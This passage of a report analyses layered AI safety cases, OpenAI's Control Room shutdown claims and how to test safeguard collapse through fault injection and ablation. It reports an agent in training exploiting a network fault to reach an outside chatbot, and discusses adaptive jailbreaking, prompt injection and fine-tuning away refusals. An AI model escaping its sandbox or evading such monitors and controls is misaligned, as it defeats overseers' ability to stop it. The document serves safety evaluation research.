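- The operational layer uses the robot's sensors to check that conditions are ones in which the robot has permission to act. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements from moment to moment. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

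Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, it provides its guarantee with some probability. The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee is the functional layer's assumption. The probability that the whole system is safe is then

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given O and U),

where U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. If the three probabilities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the system is safe in 94.1% of runs. The paper warns about the effect of a four-point error in the middle number. If it is really 0.94, the system is safe in only 90.3% of runs.

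Observations can refute the numbers put into this formula, but not the formula itself, which is true of any three events. If a developer certifies the robot at 94% and it is safe in only 800 of its first 1,000 runs, the certificate was wrong.

The probabilities are hard to measure, however. Each step in an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so a thousand steps are much less informative than a thousand separate trials. Uncertainty also accumulates across layers. If each probability is known only to lie between 0.98 and 1, the product could be anywhere from 0.94 to 1. A developer who replaces the language model has to measure every probability again.

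Correlated failures make a safeguard stack less safe, but they make the care robot safer, because it is safe only if every guarantee holds. When failures coincide, more runs have no failure. If each of three guarantees fails in 1% of runs, about 3% of runs are unsafe when the failures are independent, but only 1% are when they always coincide. According to the paper, assuming independence therefore gives too pessimistic an estimate when all the layers use the same language model.

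One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. It calculates a lower limit on safety by adding each layer's probability of not failing, subtracting 2, and adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. If all three layers fail together in 1% of runs and never fail otherwise, the formula gives 2.97 − 2 + 0.03 = 1. That would make the system safe in every run, but it is safe in only 99%. The formula overcounts runs in which all three layers fail. Multiplying the sum for the pairs by two-thirds would make it a valid lower limit. The error is worst when one fault disables every layer, which is the case a safety engineer most needs to get right.

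The argument that three layers are necessary depends on when information becomes available. The robot receives the request first, observes the state of the corridor once it looks around, and observes the resident's movements only while driving, so a check at the start can't cover all three. This is a good argument for checking at several different times, but a weaker one for three separately certified layers, since one program could make each check as the information arrives.

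The paper answers that a successful design with fewer layers must "implicitly reconstruct the three-stage structure within a single component". A single program that kept residents perfectly safe would then count as three hidden layers, not as a counterexample. Similarly, if a robot were so light and slow that it couldn't hurt anyone, its makers could certify its movements before switching it on, but a defender could still call its weak motors a functional layer. This is the "no true Scotsman" problem again, and avoiding it would require a rule, fixed in advance, for counting the layers in someone else's design.

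The paper cites a safety benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60%. The agents did much worse on the safety of their actions (30.4%) than on the safety of what they wrote (68.4%). The paper calls these results consistent with its argument but not proof of it. The benchmark didn't compare agents with one layer of checks to agents with three, so it can't show that more layers would have helped.

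One testable part of the claim is that separate layers make a system's safety easier to estimate. One team could build the care robot with three certified layers, and another could build it with a single program that has the same information. Each team would predict how often its robot will break a rule or touch someone in the next 10,000 runs. If the second team's predictions were just as accurate over many trials, the three layers would have lost their main advantage.

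The contracts also contain an unusual collapse claim. Under the ordinary logic of such contracts, a layer guarantees nothing when its assumption is false, so leaving the certified conditions cancels every later guarantee. The developer is then no longer entitled to promise safe behavior, although the robot may still cross an uncertified corridor without touching anyone.

The paper proposes replacing this with a form of graceful degradation, in which a small departure from the assumptions weakens the guarantee by no more than a proportionate amount. This is testable for a corridor. If the light is slightly below the certified level and collisions become ten times as common, the new contract is false. For language, the paper says that a suitable measure of distance is missing. "Disturb the residents" and "do not disturb the residents" differ by only two words, but this is not a small departure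 by any sensible measure.

### OpenAI's claims, with and without numbers

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for training as well as release, which partly answers the objection from York. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It is therefore describing an aim, which a gap in the current documents would not refute.

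OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes OpenAI's four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The emphasis changes as a model moves towards release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model in ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so its training and the classifiers matter more. A model has to pass a safety review before each move.

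The most precise claim concerns Control Room, a system for stopping models across OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This claim is easy to test because it specifies the layer, the action, the behaviour and the time limit. Engineers could stop randomly chosen jobs and record when each produced its last output. Any output more than 35 seconds after the decision to stop a job would refute the claim. If 300 stops all succeeded, the true failure rate would probably be below 1%.

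Control Room also has a collapse claim that its designers want to be true. If Control Room itself fails, the models are supposed to stop producing output. The designers deliberately made the higher behaviour depend on the lower layer, because a model that nobody can stop is more dangerous than one that has stopped unnecessarily. Engineers could test the claim by switching Control Room off and checking whether the models still produce output.

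The 35-second claim is precise, but it covers only the time after someone decides to stop a job. On September 20, an agent in training found a fault in OpenAI's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the job. Stopping every job within 35 seconds of the order would not prevent a delay like that, since most of it could come before the order. Barrett and colleagues' challenge about the time between detection and response applies here. A more useful claim would limit the time from the first forbidden action to the last.

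OpenAI's other claims vary in how easily an observation could contradict them.

| Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Output stops within 35 seconds of the decision. | One job that runs longer |
| Output stops if Control Room fails. | Any output after engineers switch it off |
| OpenAI monitors all internal use of models with tools. | One unmonitored session |
| If one layer fails, the others prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alarm. | A harmful failure that every other layer missed |
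| Risks are "sufficiently minimized". | Nothing, until someone sets a level |

The claim about monitoring has no number, but the word "all" makes it just as strict. The claim about the other layers is easier to defend, because an alarm counts as success even if the harm still happens. By that standard, the layers partly worked in the Hugging Face incident, where a security tool raised an alarm and staff let the test continue.

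The last claim, which OpenAI also made about GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for deciding whether a dangerous capability is under control. Under version 2, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation. The claim therefore describes the outcome of a decision, not a level of risk. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A new version could fix this by stating a level of risk, or at least by listing results that would stop a release.

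Outsiders also need to see the case to look for defeaters. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could find defeaters that OpenAI's staff have missed, but others can check those findings only if the assessors can publish them.

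## What experiment would refute the claim that compromising a lower layer collapses higher behaviour?

An assessor with inside access to a layered system could test the collapse claim directly by deliberately damaging the lower layer and measuring the effect on higher behaviour. Engineers call this fault injection. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), they use it because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a running system. In neural networks, the usual equivalent is ablation, in which researchers delete or overwrite part of the network.

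Before the test, researchers have to specify which layer they will compromise and how, which behaviour should collapse, how much of it must be lost to count as a collapse, and over what period. They also need a way to measure that loss.

### Measuring the loss

The assessor scores the same task under three conditions:

- **H₁:** both layers work.
- **H₀:** the lower layer is compromised.
- **B:** the lower layer works, but the higher layer is absent.

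The higher layer contributes H₁ − B, and the compromise costs H₁ − H₀. The share of the contribution that is lost is therefore

share lost = (H₁ − H₀) / (H₁ − B).

In an invented example, a robot crosses a furnished room in 90% of runs. When an engineer compromises its avoidance layer, it succeeds in 50%. With avoidance working but no higher layer, it gets across by luck in 10%. The compromise therefore removes (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.10), or half, of the higher layer's contribution. This contradicts both the claim of total collapse and the milder claim that at least 90% of the contribution disappears. It fits graceful degradation, provided the robot still behaves sensibly in failed runs.

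Two more invented cases show why B matters.

| H₁ | H₀ | B | Share lost | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% | The higher layer still does half its work. |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 89% | The higher layer adds almost nothing. |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 106% | The robot would do better without the higher layer. |

Published experiments often leave B out. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into the tools that language-model agents were using, and the agents' average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Suppose the tools are the lower layer and the agent's planning of tool calls is the higher one. B is then the score the same model would get by answering from memory, which none of the experiment's three conditions measured. The agents would have lost 60% of what the planning contributed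 if B were 0, and 95% if B were 3.

The score must also be sensitive enough to show damage. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, deleted parts of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The intact model got every arithmetic question wrong, so no deletion could lower its accuracy. On a copying task it scored 99.5%, but it could become much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. For a robot, the distance it keeps from obstacles would be a similarly sensitive measure.

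The lower layer may earn part of the score by itself. A fourth condition, with the lower layer compromised and the higher layer absent, can separate the two layers' contributions. If the robot never crosses the room in that condition, the higher layer still contributes 50 percentage points after the compromise, compared with 80 before, a loss of 37.5%. The rest of the drop in the score comes from losing what the lower layer achieved by itself.

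### Controls

Disturbing any part of a system may do some damage, whatever that part does. In *Decoupling Actions from Consequences*, rats given a sham brain operation performed worse at a learned task than untreated rats, although the operation destroyed very little tissue. Comparing lesioned rats only with untreated rats would have mixed up the effects of surgery with those of the missing tissue. An experiment on layers can avoid this problem by comparing the real compromise with a sham change of equal size.

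Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this in networks that classify images. They replaced the output of one block with its average. As a sham, they shuffled the numbers in that change and applied it at the same place, which kept its size but broke its match with what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision network, the real and sham changes reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, differing by less than 0.05 percentage points on average. Most of the damage, which was small, therefore came from disturbing the network at that place. In another network, DeiT-Small, the real change was up to 4.2 points worse than the sham, so the method can detect the loss of a block's content when that content matters.

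The assessor also has to check that the intervention acted on the intended component. Huang found that a program meant to delete one attention head at a time acted after the network had mixed the heads' outputs. Its results were almost uncorrelated with those of a corrected version (r = 0.057), and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

A test can mislead if the damage removes only the higher layer's way of acting, as in locked-in syndrome, so the assessor needs a second output to observe. It can also mislead if the behaviour survives because it bypasses the damaged layer. One of Iannillo and colleagues' agents did unit conversions from memory, and a language model judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use. Of the 450 runs with fault injection on, 55 met no fault, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding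 those 55 runs raised the average drop in score from 60% to 67%.

Brains can quickly switch to other circuits when one is silenced. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, used light to silence the visual cortex of mice that had learned to detect faint patterns. Silencing it on a third of the trials severely impaired the mice. When the researchers silenced it for whole sessions instead, the mice had largely recovered by the first full day, although recordings under the same kind of light showed activity about 76% below normal. The impairment returned when the researchers went back to silencing a third of the trials. The mice apparently relied on the visual cortex whenever it was available and on other circuits when it wasn't. Testing only one schedule would therefore have shown either a severe impairment or hardly any.

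Two other controls apply to language models. Putting the same conflicting instructions in one channel, as in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, rules out a simple preference for one of the instructions. Repeating the attack with no safeguard rules out results that come from the model rather than the safeguards.

Finally, the assessor should compromise the layer in steps, for example by making the robot's avoidance layer miss 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of obstacles. The robot's success rate might fall steadily, or it might stay at 90% until the layer misses 75% of obstacles and then drop to 10%. In the second case, an assessor who tested only at 50% would wrongly conclude that the higher layer was safe from collapse.

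In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that were judging whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried much of the judgement, and changed the neurons' signal in graded doses from normal to its opposite. Fully reversing the signal removed 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the right answer, which is the same loss measure with B set to zero. Many later parts of the network responded roughly in proportion to the dose. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at held-out doses with a median error of 9% of the range.

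Most of those later parts normally opposed the neurons' effect, so weakening the neurons' signal also weakened the opposition. This can make a model look as if it is repairing itself after a deletion. A single deletion can't distinguish self-repair from weakened opposition.

### How many trials?

Ten runs per condition would be too few for the robot. With the scores in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the share lost would run from about 8% to 92%, so we couldn't rule out a 90% loss. With 100 runs per condition, the interval would run from about 37% to 63%.

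A different calculation applies when an event never happens. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a hundred trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, and bounding it at 1% takes about 300 trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the exact formula to plan small medical studies. In one example, up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin are expected to lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

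By the same formula, a damaged robot that fails all 10 runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. In the example, a 90% loss means a success rate of 18% or less, so 10 straight failures would not establish it. Sixteen straight failures would be enough if H₁ and B are already known accurately.

A count of zero is also weak evidence if the search was poor. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

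The 3/n rule fails against an attacker who adapts. The attacker's trials aren't independent, because the attacker learns from each one, and they aren't a random sample of the testers' collection of attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a filter, 300 random prompts will all fail about 97% of the time. An attacker needs to find that prompt only once and can then reuse it.

Random hardware faults show the same gap between the average and the worst case. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a language model and then ran it as an agent. Averaged over many such faults, prompt injections succeeded about as often as before. But one fault that had let an injection through raised the attack success rate from 31% to 43% when tested on the whole benchmark. The agent still completed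 its ordinary tasks as well as before, so testing only those tasks would have missed the problem. An attacker who could choose which bits to flip would look for a fault like this one.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) proposes judging a red team by how well its results separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. If each prompt in a fixed test succeeds 0.1% of the time on an unsafe system and 0.05% of the time on a safe one, about 4,400 prompts would all have to fail to give equally strong evidence of safety. A campaign that breaks 90% of both kinds of system provides no evidence of safety when it fails.

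These figures are illustrative, and the real rates are usually unknown. Testers could estimate them by planting weaknesses in some copies of a system and counting how often a red team breaks the copies with and without planted weaknesses. The estimate would cover only weaknesses like the planted ones.

### Results for four kinds of system

In the table, the collapse claim predicts that the higher layer loses at least 90% of its contribution. For each intervention, the assessor is assumed to have confirmed the damage to the lower layer.

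| System | Intervention | Refutes collapse | Supports collapse | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Make the avoidance layer miss every obstacle. | The robot crosses the room often enough to put the loss clearly below 90%. | The loss is at least 90%, and a sham change has little effect. | The robot stands still because its motor commands pass through the damaged part. |
| Instruction hierarchy | Replace the rules in the system message with an attacker's. | The model still usually follows the user over tool outputs. | It favours the user hardly more than when both instructions are in one channel. | It obeys the attacker's system message. |
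| Safeguard stack | Remove the model's refusal training. | The filter on replies still blocks most harmful ones. | The filter now blocks almost none, though it blocked most before. | More harm gets through the stack as a whole. |
| Trained weights | Fine-tune the model on harmful answers. | It still refuses far more often than the base model, including on prompts that resemble the new training data. | It refuses hardly more than the base model, and equal training on harmless answers has little effect. | It writes gibberish, or its behaviour changes in some way nobody specified. |

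People are most likely to misread the results in the last column. A model that obeys a rewritten system message is doing what the hierarchy requires, since that message has the highest rank in the test. The experiment has to check whether the model still follows the ranking of everything below that message. In a safeguard stack, losing any useful layer lets more harm through, even if the other layers work exactly as before. The collapse claim is about those other layers, so the assessor has to score the reply filter separately, on harmful replies that reach it.

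For trained weights, the harmless fine-tuning is the sham control. It is needed because training on secure code also lowered some models' alignment scores. B comes from the base model.

### "That was not a real compromise"

If the robot loses only half of its higher layer's contribution, a defender of the collapse claim can reply, sometimes correctly, that the lower layer was only partly compromised. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a trade-off in experiments that silence part of the brain. Researchers who silence too little may underestimate the area's role because the spared tissue still supports the behaviour, but silencing too much may disturb neighbouring areas and lead them to overestimate it.

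A test of a claim about a whole layer needs to compromise the whole layer, because damaging one component at a time can understate the effect. When Kousar and Zia disabled all the blocks of one type together, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from disabling each block separately. Apparently, when only one block was disabled, the others partly compensated for its loss.

The two sides can settle most of this dispute by agreeing in advance on a separate test of the lower layer. They might count the avoidance layer as compromised if it detects fewer than 5% of the obstacles placed in front of it. If the layer fails this test and the robot still crosses the room in half its runs, the defender can no longer say that the layer was working. A defender who counts a layer as compromised only when it is completely destroyed still has a testable claim, but one that doesn't cover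 the many faults and attacks that leave a layer partly working.

A defender might also object that the damage was artificial. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) explains that whether an injected fault is representative depends on the kind of change, its location, the conditions that trigger it, its context and the failure it produces. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source projects. They still call the result a stress test, because people are more likely to report faults that persist.

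Ablation has a similar problem, because setting part of a network to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore repeats its main experiments with average values instead of zeros. If behaviour collapses under only one of these methods, the method itself may be the cause.

### "The system was too small"

Laboratory robots and small language models may not behave like the largest commercial systems. This is a reasonable objection to relying on experiments with them, but it applies equally to results that support the collapse claim. Its force also depends on the claim's scope. One toy robot that keeps its higher behaviour after a lower layer is compromised would refute the claim that every layered system collapses, but it would be irrelevant to a claim about large language models only.

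Testing models of several sizes can help. Iannillo and colleagues compared two models from the same family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and found no detectable difference in the share of their scores the models kept under faults. Given the uncertainty, either model could still have a modest advantage, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to stop researchers from adjusting prompts until they get the result they want. Researchers publish their method and a rule for choosing a model, then run the test on the first eligible model released afterwards. In a trial, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on an earlier model did not produce it on the new one. A critic and a defender of the collapse claim could agree on a similar rule,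 such as the next open-weight model above a certain size, so that neither could choose a model already known to give a favourable result.

### What to fix in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows why this matters when experiments are easy to repeat. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to influence a later estimate, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none and others showed the reverse. A researcher could have reported any of these results by choosing the right combination.

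A plan for testing the collapse claim should therefore fix:

- the doses, and the check that the lower layer is compromised;
- the sham change, and how much effect it may have before the test becomes invalid;
- the ways of measuring H₁, H₀ and B, and the loss that counts as collapse;
- the number of runs, and the reasons for excluding any of them;
- the systems that the claim covers, including exact model versions.

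The last item needs checking during the experiment too. Yang requested judgements from one version of Claude Opus but received them from another in 50 of 112 batches. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses a program that checks the model's name after every reply and stops if the name is wrong.

Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, since a prompt revised fifteen times may have been kept because it gave the expected answer. Pilots are still useful for choosing thresholds. Kousar and Zia ran one before deciding how small a difference between real and sham damage they would treat as zero, and they fixed that margin before the main runs. They needed a margin because failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that there is none.

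A promising result can also weaken in a preregistered repeat. Huang first found some evidence that five attention heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078). Huang then committed to a single larger run, which found little evidence of this difference (p = 0.274).

If the researchers in the physics study find a flaw in their plan after running the experiment, they leave the original plan in place so that readers can see which criteria applied. Under the same policy, if the robot's assessor discovers that the room was too empty to test avoidance, the assessor would report the first result under the old plan and register a new test in a more crowded room.
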